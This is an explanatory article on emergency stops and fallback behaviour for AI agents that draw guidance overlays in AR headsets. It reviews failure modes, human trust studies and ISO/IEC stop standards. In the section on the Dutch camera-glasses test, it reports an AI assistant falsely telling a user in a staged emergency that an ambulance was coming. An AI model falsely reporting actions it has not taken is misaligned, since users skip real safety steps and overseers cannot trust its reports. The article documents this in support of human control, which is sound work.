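# Emergency stop and graceful degradation for AI systems that overlay guidance on a user's view

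## How guidance overlays work and how they fail

Augmented reality draws computer-generated text, arrows or outlines over a person's view of the real scene. A guidance overlay is a drawing that shows the person what to do or where to look, such as a box around the bolt to loosen, a path along the road ahead, or a line of text with the next step. Headsets, smart glasses, car windscreens and cockpit displays can show guidance overlays. In older systems, an engineer wrote the instructions beforehand and the machine only placed them. In newer ones, an AI system, called the agent, interprets the scene and the task and decides what guidance to show. The wearer here means anyone whose view carries the overlay, including a driver or pilot behind a head-up display, which reflects an image off glass in the line of sight.

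Engineers in other fields have long used two provisions for machines that go wrong. An emergency stop is a deliberate human action that halts the machine at once and keeps it halted until someone deliberately resets it. For an overlay, that means removing the guidance and keeping it off. Graceful degradation means that a system that loses a part falls back to a smaller set of functions that still work, instead of failing completely or continuing as if the part still worked. Both are harder to apply to an overlay than to a lathe. Anyone can see that a lathe has stopped, but an empty view through a headset may mean either that the agent has nothing to add or that it crashed a minute ago. A crisp, steady arrow may also be based on a wrong guess about which valve is which.

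### From camera frame to overlay

An error can enter at any stage between the headset's sensors and the wearer's eye. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset in enough detail to follow these stages one at a time. A team from New York University and the defence company Northrop Grumman developed TIM on simple recipes, then tried it on battlefield first aid and on the monitoring of copilots.

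As a cook spreads nut butter on a tortilla, the headset captures a camera frame in colour and with depth. It also records sound, hand pose, gaze direction, head position and motion sensor readings. The system needs the head position to keep a label on a jar while the cook moves around. Engineers call this alignment between an overlay and its real object "registration".

The frame then goes to a data manager, which uses the messaging service Redis Streams. Each camera feed, sensor and model output has its own stream, and any component can publish to a stream or subscribe to one. Components communicate asynchronously, posting results without waiting for a reader, so one slow model does not hold up the others. A drawback of publish-and-subscribe designs in general is that when a component crashes, its stream stops growing, and unless the developers have added a check, everything downstream continues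 with the last value it received.

The next stage is scene recognition, for which TIM has two methods. The first turns actions, objects and sounds into numerical features. A recurrent neural network, a model that retains information from earlier inputs, then uses these features to predict the current step. The second method detects and tracks individual objects and classifies the state of each, so it can distinguish a bare tortilla from one with nut butter.

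The HoloLens camera covers only part of the scene, so objects leave the frame whenever the cook turns away. TIM keeps track of them with what McGowan and colleagues call 3D memory. It stores each detected object's identity, class and position in the room, and assumes the object is stationary unless the cook moves it. An arrow can therefore point to a jar behind the cook. If somebody else has taken the jar, however, the arrow would still point to where it was.

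Next, the agent estimates the current step. In one version, TIM uses a dependency graph whose nodes are the steps of the task and whose edges are object states. The step "spread nut butter onto tortilla" counts as complete when recognition outputs the state "tortilla-with-nut-butter", and only then can the next step begin. The alternative is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees and also takes into account which hand is touching which object. McGowan and colleagues value the graph because it is predictable and deterministic, but it is so only for the object states it receives, so a wrong state predictably leads to a wrong step. The team's illustrations include a session in which the perception model mistook a jar of peanut butter for a jar of jelly.

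The interface module turns the estimate into visual guidance. A panel that stays with the wearer shows the task name, the current step out of the total and the status of the voice assistant, with buttons for moving to the previous or next step by hand. Blue labels mark the objects that the step requires, and a floating arrow can point to them. GPT-3 shortens the instructions and adds locations, so that "place a red cup on top of the machine" becomes an instruction about the red cup in the cook's left hand. A second language model, which also takes images as input, compares the cook's actions with the recipe and triggers pop-ups, animated icons or a spoken warning when it detects a deviation. Each rewriting can introduce an error after the reasoning is finished, so a correct step can still reach the wearer with "left" in place of "right".

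On a headset, system software called the compositor combines the visual output of all applications into the final image. None of TIM's four modules (data manager, models, interface and storage) does this. The compositor typically also shifts the image at the last moment to match the newest head position, since the head has moved while the application was drawing. It is the last software to process the image before it is displayed, and it can keep working after an application has hung.

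By the time the arrow appears, the camera frame it is based on is already old. This is one reason McGowan and colleagues list low latency among the three crucial requirements for such a system. A short lag rarely matters in a kitchen, but it matters much more when the object is a moving car or a patient.

### What "off" means on two kinds of display

The last stage is the display, and headsets use two main kinds. In an optical see-through display, such as the HoloLens 2, the wearer looks at the real scene through glass, and the device adds light on top. Head-up displays in cars and aircraft work the same way. In a video pass-through display, such as Apple's Vision Pro or Meta's Quest 3, the wearer sees the scene only on screens in front of the eyes, which show camera video with the overlays added.

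Cutting the power to an optical display is a sound way to stop the guidance, because the wearer can still see her surroundings through it. On a pass-through display this is dangerous, because the wearer can't see anything until she takes the headset off, and a technician on a ladder may not have a free hand to do that. An emergency stop on a pass-through headset therefore has to remove the guidance while the cameras, compositor and screens keep running, so it depends on some of the same components that may have failed.

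A freeze also looks different on optical displays and pass-through headsets. If an optical display freezes, the overlay stays still while the scene behind it keeps moving, and the wearer can usually tell by turning her head. If the whole picture freezes on a pass-through headset, her view of the scene freezes too. She will notice when she turns her head, but if she is standing still and watching a gauge, she could spend several seconds looking at an outdated image of it.

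These differences follow from how engineers build the two displays, so they don't need experimental confirmation. How much they matter in practice is less clear. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026), a review of the evidence on factory use, finds that sickness and eye strain are worse with pass-through displays. That finding is relevant to how long a person can wear the device, but not to what happens when the device fails.

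### An invented example: the pump

The plant, people and incidents in this example are invented. A technician at a water works has to replace a pump seal. She wears an optical see-through headset, which tracks her head and runs the compositor on the device. The agent runs in a distant data centre and reaches the headset over the plant's wireless network. An expert in another city watches the headset's camera feed, talks to her, and can place his own markers in her view. The technician and the expert are both operators, meaning that each has the authority to stop or resume guidance.

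The job has a fixed order. She cuts the power to the motor and locks the switch. She closes the suction and discharge valves, opens the drain, and checks that the pressure gauge reads zero. She loosens the bolts of the seal housing only after these steps, because loosening them under pressure could injure her.

The headset, the network, the agent and the expert's link can each fail while the others keep working. If the network drops, for example, the headset can still track the user's head and draw a sharp arrow on a drain valve, but it receives no new judgement about whether the arrow should be there.

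### Lost or misleading, announced or silent

Most failures of guidance can be classified by whether the wearer loses the guidance or is misled by it, and by whether anything alerts her to the failure. In a silent failure, the guidance is wrong, stale or absent and the wearer gets no sign of it. Applied to the pump, these two distinctions give four situations.

| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
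| **Guidance lost** | The network drops. The headset clears the view and shows "guidance off". | The agent crashes. The view is empty, just as it is when the agent has nothing to add. |
| **Guidance misleading** | Tracking degrades. The arrow stays, with the note "position uncertain". | The arrow rests on the discharge valve, and the instruction means the suction valve. |

Whether a failure counts as announced depends on what reaches the wearer, regardless of the underlying fault. If a connection drops, the loss is announced if the headset clears the view and posts a notice, but silent and misleading if it leaves the last arrow up. A system may even record uncertainty without showing it to the wearer. TIM records confidence scores for its models' outputs, but McGowan and colleagues describe these scores as part of a debugging tool for developers. They list commands, step numbers, task names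 and the voice assistant's status as the items on the wearer's panel.

Silent loss is easy to overlook because the absence of a warning can look normal. TIM filters out information it classes as irrelevant and issues a warning when it detects a deviation, so a cook who sees no warning cannot tell whether the step was correct or the error detector has failed. The nearest reported parallel involves heart monitors, not overlays. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 16 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that AI-assisted monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the incidents to data display problems rather than the AI. If the company is right, an alarm can go missing because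 of a fault outside the model.

Misleading guidance takes more varied forms, the simplest of which is frozen content. Suppose the technician's panel reads "gauge at zero, loosen the bolts" when the network drops, and a colleague then reopens the suction valve. The pump fills, but the panel still shows the same instruction. Because the headset keeps tracking her head, the panel stays in place on the housing as she moves, without the jerking or drifting that would make her suspicious. She therefore can't detect the fault by turning her head, as she could if the whole display had frozen.

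Misregistration puts the right content in the wrong place. Chinichian and Palm cite factory-scale measurements by Feigl and colleagues of commercial tracking software, including that of the HoloLens. Over an area of about 1,600 square metres, the average position error was about 17 metres. The software also misjudged distance by roughly 14.4 centimetres per metre walked, which alone adds up to about 17 metres by the end of the 120-metre test paths. At that rate, walking two metres, say from a pump to its control panel, would add nearly 30 centimetres of error, enough to move a label to the neighbouring valve. But errors measured on long walks may not scale down proportionally, and a headset that has mapped one small room may do far better. Chinichian and Palm, who work for an augmented reality company, say that later commercial software has not solved this problem in large, changing factories.

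An overlay can show the wrong task step even when it names every object correctly and puts every label in the right place. In 2024, Chiou, Price and colleagues described an assistant named AMIGOS, which helps with cooking, medical tasks and engine maintenance. When a user makes tea, the camera cannot always see inside the cup, so AMIGOS may infer that the teabag is in the cup after detecting it over the cup. This inference is usually right, but if the user was only moving the teabag out of the way, the guidance advances a step too early. The guidance can also stall if the user's hand hides the key action from the camera, because the system keeps waiting for a condition that never occurs. The team's remedy is to have the assistant state its evidence, such as having detected the teabag over the cup, so that the user can spot a bad inference. The researchers describe how these errors arise but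 do not measure how often. In an outside evaluation by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, participants were pleased with how accurately AMIGOS recognised steps.

An overlay can do harm by blocking the view even when its content is correct. When the technician crouches to reach the drain, the instruction panel lies between her eyes and the pressure gauge. The text is current and the panel is exactly where the agent placed it, but she cannot read the one instrument that would warn her. Of all these failures, obstruction fits the two distinctions least well, because she loses part of the real scene rather than part of the guidance. Drift makes obstruction more likely. Chinichian and Palm point out that an overlay that slides off its object can hide a hazard it was meant to highlight. To reduce obstruction, TIM collapses its task menu until the wearer looks at it, and the AMIGOS team worked on window positions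 that keep the workspace clear.

The remaining form is a false report of an action rather than an instruction. The wearer sees or hears that something has happened, such as "motor isolated" or "expert notified", when it has not. Such a message is particularly bad for safety because it leads the wearer to skip a step they would otherwise have taken. A false report of this kind has occurred in a real test.

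### The Dutch test of AI glasses

In September and October 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which also supervises AI in the Netherlands, tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale there. It published the results in November as *AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* ("AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass"). The models cost from under €100 to more than €500, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice*. The authority tested two of the six for longer, in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake.

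In one trial, the tester staged an emergency and asked for advice on resuscitation. One pair of camera glasses responded several times that an ambulance was on its way, but nobody had alerted the emergency services, according to the authority's statement as reported in Blik op nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*. *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP*, a report by the Dutch news agency ANP, notes that the user may conclude there is no need to call 112, the European emergency number. The authority also found mistakes when the glasses read medicine leaflets and interpreted warnings about extreme weather.

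The published accounts do not explain what caused the false message. One plausible explanation is that a language model can produce the sentence "an ambulance is on its way" whether or not any software has placed a call, because such sentences are common in conversations about emergencies. The accounts also do not mention a display in the glasses, so the finding is about a wearable AI assistant, and applying it to overlays is an inference. It is a small one, since an assistant that can generate the sentence for a loudspeaker can also generate it for a text panel. But a single staged emergency is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the authority withheld the brands because it had tested only a sample.

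*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (anoni.net, 2026) also reports that all the AI functions tested ran on external servers, mostly outside the European Union. The network connection is therefore part of the guidance system, as it is for the technician at the pump. In the same tests, five of the six pairs kept recording with a sticker over the recording light, although manufacturers had said the glasses could not record with the light covered. The light protects bystanders' privacy and has nothing to do with guidance, but the result shows that a manufacturer's description of a protective function is poor evidence that the function works.

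### The TruDi reports

TruDi, an AI-assisted surgical navigation system, has faced injury allegations. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but it is not a headset. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson unit that then distributed TruDi, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

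Reuters found that the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. All of these reports are unconfirmed. Integra LifeSciences, which has owned TruDi since 2024, denies any causal link and says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event occurred.

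The increase from eight reports before the software was added to a hundred afterward is weak evidence that the software caused harm. Reuters does not give the number of operations in either period, so the counts cannot be converted into rates. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it cautions that such reports cannot establish blame by themselves. The added software marks anatomy and plans paths, but most of the alleged injuries involve the position of the instruments, which a navigation system can get wrong without any machine learning. Reports about AI devices also seldom help locate the fault. Of at least 1,401 that concern devices on the FDA's list of AI products, Reuters found at least 115 that mention software, algorithms or programming.

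If the allegations are true, the failure was misleading and silent. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies the brain. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits. Reuters could not verify them, and a protective order keeps the surgeon's records from public view.

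## What people do when guidance is wrong or disappears

An emergency stop that a person has to press works only if she notices that something is wrong, blames the guidance rather than herself, and reaches the control in time. Experiments on overlays have mostly tested whether people notice at all. The results are discouraging, though less clear than they look from the headline numbers.

The technician at the pump could go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. The overlay can hold her attention, so she misses a leak beside the valve even though the guidance is correct. She can look straight at the wrong valve and accept it because an arrow points there. Or she can follow arrows for so long that, when they vanish, she no longer knows which step she is on or how to do it alone. A more accurate agent would send her to the wrong valve less often, but it would not help her notice the leak,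 and it might make her more dependent on the arrows.

### Attention held by the overlay

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something unexpected in plain view while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on whether augmented reality makes surgical staff more prone to it. Two were by Dixon and colleagues, one by Marcus and colleagues, and one by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues. The researchers left something unexpected in the scene and counted how many people noticed it, but none of the experiments tested faulty guidance.

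| Experiment | Unexpected item | Noticed with overlay | Noticed without overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first | Screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Dixon, first | Displaced optic nerve | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | 8 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Dixon, second | Displaced optic nerve | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | 10 of 30 | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen |
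| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at the edge | 12 of 49 | 7 of 24 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Suture in the centre | 44 of 49 | 22 of 24 |

In Dixon and colleagues' first experiment, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a camera for looking inside the body, to a target in a model cadaver. Fifteen of them saw the outlines of arteries and nerves over the camera picture, and they navigated more accurately than the 17 who saw only the picture. But only one of the 15 noticed either of two anomalies, a screw and a displaced nerve, compared with 12 of the 17.

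This is weaker evidence against overlays than it looks, because the comparison group had no outlines at all. The difference could come from following guidance of any kind, wherever it appears. The second experiment is a fairer test, because all 50 surgeons and residents received the same navigation information, half as an overlay and half on a second monitor. The overlay group still missed the screw more often and navigated no better this time, while almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. In Marcus and colleagues' experiment, medical students and junior doctors with guidance on a separate screen missed the clip about as often as those with an overlay.

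Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no real effect of the overlay. Their 73 surgeons and surgical residents only watched a video of an operation, so they had no equipment to manage. Workload did matter. Of the 39 people asked to count instrument movements, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. Much of the blindness in the other experiments may therefore come from the effort of following guidance. If so, moving the same guidance from a headset to a tablet would only partly fix it.

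The groups were small, and Hults and colleagues criticise how the researchers counted who noticed the unexpected objects. Three of the experiments used two objects, so anyone who spotted one was already on the lookout for more. Dixon and colleagues asked four increasingly pointed questions and did not say which answer made someone a "noticer". The surgeons in that study were watching a camera picture, so applying the result to headsets is an inference. That inference has some support from other fields. Hults and colleagues cite drivers with augmented head-up displays who were less likely to see pedestrians crossing, and pilots with head-mounted displays who kept to their flight path better but missed more critical events.

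*Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety* (Camacho-Fidalgo, Judkins and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had to walk, crouch and climb. Sixty participants, few of whom were familiar with ships, played novice marine surveyors in a mock-up of a cargo ship's steering gear room. They checked an inventory, read gauges, turned valves and dealt with an alarm while a human expert guided them over Microsoft Teams. Each used one of three devices: the Trimble XR10 (a HoloLens 2 adapted for work sites), the RealWear Navigator 520 (which has a small screen below the right eye) or a phone. Sensors around the room recorded collisions.

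XR10 users hit their heads an average of 1.2 times in the storage room, Navigator users 0.25 times, and phone users never. On one side of a raised platform, the averages were 7.2 for XR10 users, 3.6 for Navigator users and 3.1 for phone users. XR10 users also knocked their feet and knees more often at the storage room door. The devices did not differ significantly on low pipes, simulated spills or a simulated hole in the floor.

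It is unclear how much distraction contributed to the XR10 users' extra head strikes. They sometimes left a virtual panel pinned in one area and had to go back through low doorways to get it. Sensors at a door on the other side of the platform recorded nearly twice as many crossings for them as for the other two groups, roughly the same ratio as for the head strikes. The headset's weight may also have contributed. One participant complained that the panel at times "blocked my vision when it did not track well". According to the abstract, headset wearers missed more hazards, but the questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups in the hazards they recalled. The Navigator group did about as well as the phone group on collisions, so wearing a display on the head was probably not the main problem. Navigator users could choose when to look at the screen, whereas the XR10's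 panels stayed in view.

*Toward Safer Augmented Reality* (Cheng, 2025) describes a laboratory study that shows how strongly virtual content can hold attention. Cheng and colleagues had 21 people wear a video pass-through headset, face a real monitor, and count the red cards in a series of virtual playing cards. During the count, the monitor displayed a message to raise a hand immediately. The message grew to full size and its background began to flash. Thirteen people raised a hand only after the cards had gone, including ten of the 16 whom the researchers had told beforehand to stay aware of the real world.

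This result is mildly encouraging for emergency stops, since people looked up once the view was clear. But the counting ended when the cards disappeared, so the experiment cannot show whether the cards or the counting had held their attention. The result also means that a warning on a real gauge or control panel may go unread while an overlay keeps the wearer busy.

### Trust in a wrong cue

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, gave people something close to a way to reject guidance. Fifty-six psychology students wore a HoloLens 2 and searched a room for one of 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched either unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked it, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

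For 28 of the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. On those trials, a lookalike that differed in features such as colour and shape replaced the target in the room. The researchers told these students that the cues might be unreliable and that they could select a plain blue block to report that the target was absent.

The students answered correctly on 89% of trials when the arrow was correct and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%, and the map did about as badly as the arrow. Unaided students scored about 65%, but this is not an exact baseline for the wrong-cue trials, because unaided students could usually find the target somewhere in the room. People took longer when the cue was wrong, which Warden and colleagues interpret as a sign that they sometimes suspected an error. If so, many hesitated but still followed the arrow.

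Results with the arrow and the picture differed partly because students with the picture could compare it with the object in front of them, while students with the arrow had to remember what they had seen before the search. A simple precaution for the pump might therefore be to show a photograph of the suction valve and its tag number alongside the arrow, so that the technician can check the arrow against them.

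Students hunting for toy blocks have little at stake, but Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers received cues to possible enemy targets that were right 85% of the time. Correct cues helped the soldiers more when they appeared as an arrow in a headset than on a handheld display, but wrong cues also misled them more in the headset.

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people wearing Apple Vision Pro headsets to choose the quickest of four coffee machines in a two-floor building. Participants had 20 seconds to weigh walking distance against the length of the queue. One condition showed them the machines and queues through the walls, at full size and in their true positions, and the other showed them a flat map. A simulated AI adviser recommended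 the best machine in five of every eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one. The researchers told participants that its suggestions could be wrong, but not how often.

Of the three bad suggestions in each block of eight, people accepted an average of 1.41 (nearly half) with the see-through view and 0.72 (about a quarter) with the map. Choosing the best machine earned one point and choosing a mediocre one earned half a point. On this scale, median accuracy was 0.70 with the see-through view and 0.88 with the map. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 0.75, slightly better than people did with the see-through view. They were just as confident in their choices with the see-through view as with the map.

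The see-through view was also harder to read, which limits what can be concluded about trust from the experiment. Figures in the queues overlapped, and a machine behind a wall looked close even when the walk was long. Median accuracy without AI was only 0.66 in that view. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they usually made their own choice and then checked it against the AI. With the see-through view, they often started from the AI's suggestion. Some found the suggestion more convincing because it appeared as a realistic object in the building, but others used it to avoid working through a confusing view. Liu and colleagues think the difficulty of checking explains the result better than blind trust does. Their participants were aged 18 to 28 and didn't have to walk anywhere, so the result may not transfer to a technician who has worked on the same pump for years.

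People rely less on guidance when it is less accurate. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search terrain for camouflaged targets. Markers pointed out some targets and were either always right or right 75% of the time. The markers helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the markers were less reliable. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports the same pattern for unexpected targets that appeared together with a marked object.

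Wearers who rarely see a mistake have good reason to stop checking, so improving an agent is likely to make them worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Error rates of 17% or 25% give laboratory studies enough failures to count. A product with a 1% error rate would fail far less often, but its users would probably catch a smaller share of the failures than these participants did.

### Faults that people do notice

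*NavSight in the Wild* (2026) reports on low-vision users of NavSight, a phone app that highlights objects outdoors. Every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see themselves. One saw that the app had marked a drink bottle on the ground as a pole but had not marked a nearby bench. Several worked out when the app made errors and changed how they used it, for instance by holding the phone upright.

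People noticed some errors, but interviews can't show how many they missed. The errors they described were also easy to check, because a bottle and a pole look different. At the pump, the suction and discharge valves may look identical, and the technician can't tell from the arrow that the agent has mixed them up. A stop button is useful for visible faults such as flicker, drift and absurd labels, but it protects much less against guidance that looks right.

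Noticing that guidance is wrong can also leave people unsure what to do. In a second task from the same study, Cheng reports, participants had to click as soon as a box on the real monitor turned green. When the headset drew a green box over the view while the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 clicked. The false box was partly transparent and slightly out of line, so the real one remained visible. One participant, who could tell that the green was outside the screen, recalled wondering "should I follow that? Or should I keep following the screen?" In interviews, nine of 20 said they had not known how to respond when a manipulation first appeared.

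The false boxes also had an after-effect. In rounds without one, participants were unusually slow on 33 of 84 clicks, compared with 10 of 168 before the manipulations began. A wearer who has caught one wrong instruction may likewise hesitate over the next correct one. But Cheng and colleagues did not compare the false boxes with harmless ones, so part of the slowing may be a reaction to anything that suddenly appears in view. They recruited participants through their own department and personal contacts, and nobody had told the participants what the virtual boxes were for. People who have learned what an overlay means and what to do when it conflicts with the scene might respond faster.

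### When the guidance ends

There is much less evidence about what happens when guidance disappears partway through a job. The closest overlay result comes from the coffee machine experiment and is reassuring. After each choice, Liu and colleagues cleared the display and asked people to point to the machine they had picked. They made fewer errors after using the see-through view than after using the map. Seeing a target in its true position apparently gave them a better sense of where it was, even though it had made them worse at choosing. However, they only had to remember the position for a few seconds and had no unfinished task to resume.

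The evidence on longer-term effects comes from automation in general. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to study the effects of machines taking over more of a task. They counted automation as more extensive if it moved from gathering information towards deciding and acting, or did more of the work at any of these stages. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. By that measure, an overlay that labels the valves automates less than one that tells the technician which valve to close. The second should therefore leave the technician worse prepared for a failure, though this prediction still needs to be tested on overlays.

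Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Research on partly automated cars also gives some reason for caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

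The loss of overlay guidance is harder to notice than the loss of automated steering, but overlay users keep practicing the manual work. A driver can see and feel a car drift when it quietly stops steering, whereas the pump looks the same to a technician after an agent quietly stops giving guidance. She has been turning the valves herself, so she stays in practice. She is more likely to forget which valves she has closed, whether she has checked the gauge, and why the next step has to wait, because she has little reason to remember the steps if she lets the overlay keep track of them.

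### How overlays can prevent errors and cause them

Surgeons in the first Dixon experiment navigated more accurately with outlines, so the findings above don't mean that overlays make people worse at their jobs on average. The review *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* links some surgical errors to looking away from the patient at a separate navigation screen, and reports that overlays change how often surgeons have to shift their attention. AI guidance can also help with the wearer's own mistakes. People who used the *RegulAR* (2026) assistant, which recognises errors in step-by-step tasks, said they better understood where an error had occurred, what it affected and how urgent it was. Some wanted less intrusive guidance and more control.

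If *e* is the share of arrows that are wrong, Warden and colleagues' results give an average accuracy with the arrow of 89(1 − *e*) + 13*e*, or 89 − 76*e* per cent. At an error rate of 17% this is about 76%, compared with the 65% that people managed unaided. Accuracy with the arrow falls to the unaided level only when nearly a third of its cues are wrong. The same calculation for the picture gives 80 − 37*e*, so people are more accurate with the arrow than with the picture as long as fewer than about 23% of cues are wrong. These thresholds assume that people trust the cues equally at every error rate, and Yeh and Wickens's results suggest that they don't.

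An average also treats every mistake as equally bad. In 100 searches with 17 wrong arrows, people would make about nine mistakes when the arrow was right and 15 when it was wrong, compared with 35 if they had no arrows. If a mistake made by following a wrong arrow does more than about 1.75 times the harm of an ordinary one, the arrows do more harm than good, even though they reduce the total number of mistakes. With only one wrong arrow in 100, that threshold rises to more than 20 times. Loosening a seal housing under pressure could easily be 20 times worse than spending a minute at the wrong valve.

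## Stopping guidance at once

If the technician at the pump suspects an arrow is wrong, she should be able to remove it without first working out what has failed. For the same purpose, factory machines have an emergency stop, usually a red button that stays down once pressed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, is the international standard for how such a stop must behave.

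A single human action triggers the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. The stop then latches, so no start command has any effect until someone resets it. The reset only makes a restart possible, and restarting the machine takes a separate action.

Two other requirements are relevant to headsets. Nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing the button. The stop also mustn't create new hazards or disable other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Some equipment may therefore have to keep running. ISO's example is a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place.

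ISO wrote the standard for machines and excluded hand-held ones, so applying it to an overlay is an analogy. But its caution that an emergency stop should supplement guards and other safeguards, not replace them, applies directly. This matters for overlays because people often follow a wrong arrow, as Warden and colleagues found.

### What the stop categories mean for a display

IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists in a table. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop because the motor has no power to brake with. *Stop categories*, from the motor drive manufacturer Lenze, permits categories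 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2. One reason for caution is that a motor that still has power can move again if its controller sends a wrong command.

Taken literally, a category 0 stop would cut power to the display. This is harmless on an optical see-through headset, but it leaves the wearer of a video pass-through headset unable to see. That violates both ISO requirements above, because it creates a new hazard and makes the wearer think about the consequences before pressing the button.

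Category 1 is a better model if "power" means the agent's access to the wearer instead of the electricity supply. The compositor removes the guidance, then the operating system withdraws the agent's permission to draw, speak or vibrate. The headset stays on. A category 2 stop would clear the view but leave those permissions in place, so a faulty agent could redraw the same arrow a second later.

Designers also need to keep an emergency stop apart from three other commands that can leave the view looking just as empty.

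| Command | What the wearer sees | What happens to the agent | How guidance returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new guidance, and a "paused" notice | It keeps its place in the task and waits | One action resumes the same step |
| Hide | No guidance | It keeps running and may move on to a later step | One action shows it again |
| Emergency stop | No guidance, and a "guidance stopped" notice | It loses access to the display, speaker and vibration | A reset, then a separate start |
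| Power-off | The real scene on an optical display, nothing on pass-through | It loses contact with the headset | A restart of the device |

Hiding the panel is the right choice when it is correct but covers the pressure gauge. If the agent has confused two valves, hiding the panel is the wrong choice because the agent keeps reasoning from its mistake. A wearer in a hurry can't always tell these cases apart, so the emergency stop should be the easiest control to find, and pressing it by mistake should do little more than delay her.

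### The controls that pilots have

Aircraft head-up displays are the closest established precedent. The eCFR's *Pilot compartment view*, a US rule for large helicopters, covers systems that show sensor images on a transparent display, including one mounted on the pilot's head. The pilot must be able to switch the imagery off and on again immediately, without taking her hands off the flight and power controls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its rules on the pilot's view through such displays in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* (2016).

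Earlier that year, the FAA had imposed a similar condition on the Gulfstream G500, a business jet (Federal Register, 2016). The jet's head-up display can show an infrared picture of the runway. The FAA reasoned that a pilot can easily see around a few thin symbols but may not be able to see through a picture that fills the display.

These rules require a control that hides the picture quickly. It is not a latched stop, because the pilot can bring the picture back just as quickly. This suits an infrared camera, since the usual problem is that the picture blocks the view, not that it is false, and a pilot about to land may want it back within seconds. The aviation rules support putting the control under the wearer's hand, but they barely address whether guidance from a suspect source should stay off.

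The US Army's operator's manual for the CH-47D Chinook helicopter, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes a display that adds flight data to the image in the pilot's night-vision goggles. A switch within quick reach on the thrust lever selects a "declutter" mode with fewer symbols. To turn the system off completely, the pilot has to reach farther, to a separate switch on the console.

Current headsets have controls that come close to a hide command. On Apple's Vision Pro, pressing a knob on the frame opens the home view. On Meta's Quest 3, a double tap on the side can switch to the camera view. On the HoloLens 2, a short press of the power button puts the headset to sleep. None of these is a latched emergency stop. They act on the device or its menus, and an agent running in a data centre can continue the task.

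### From the button to the last pixel

Suppose the technician's headset has a physical stop button. A sound design would pass the signal through four stages:

1. She presses the button, which opens an electrical contact that is normally closed. A broken wire has the same effect as a press, so this particular fault removes the guidance instead of disabling the stop.
2. A small program on the headset sets the latch, a stored value that forbids guidance.
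3. The compositor checks the latch before it assembles each frame and leaves out every layer of guidance.
4. The display shows the new frame. At 90 frames a second a frame lasts about 11 milliseconds, so the last pixel of the arrow could change two or three frames after the latch is set.

When the user presses the button, the headset removes the arrow without relying on the agent, the application or the network. It also sends the agent a stop message, but the arrow disappears whether or not the message arrives. If the headset instead sent the button press to the agent and waited for a command to clear the view, the stop would fail whenever the agent crashed or the network dropped.

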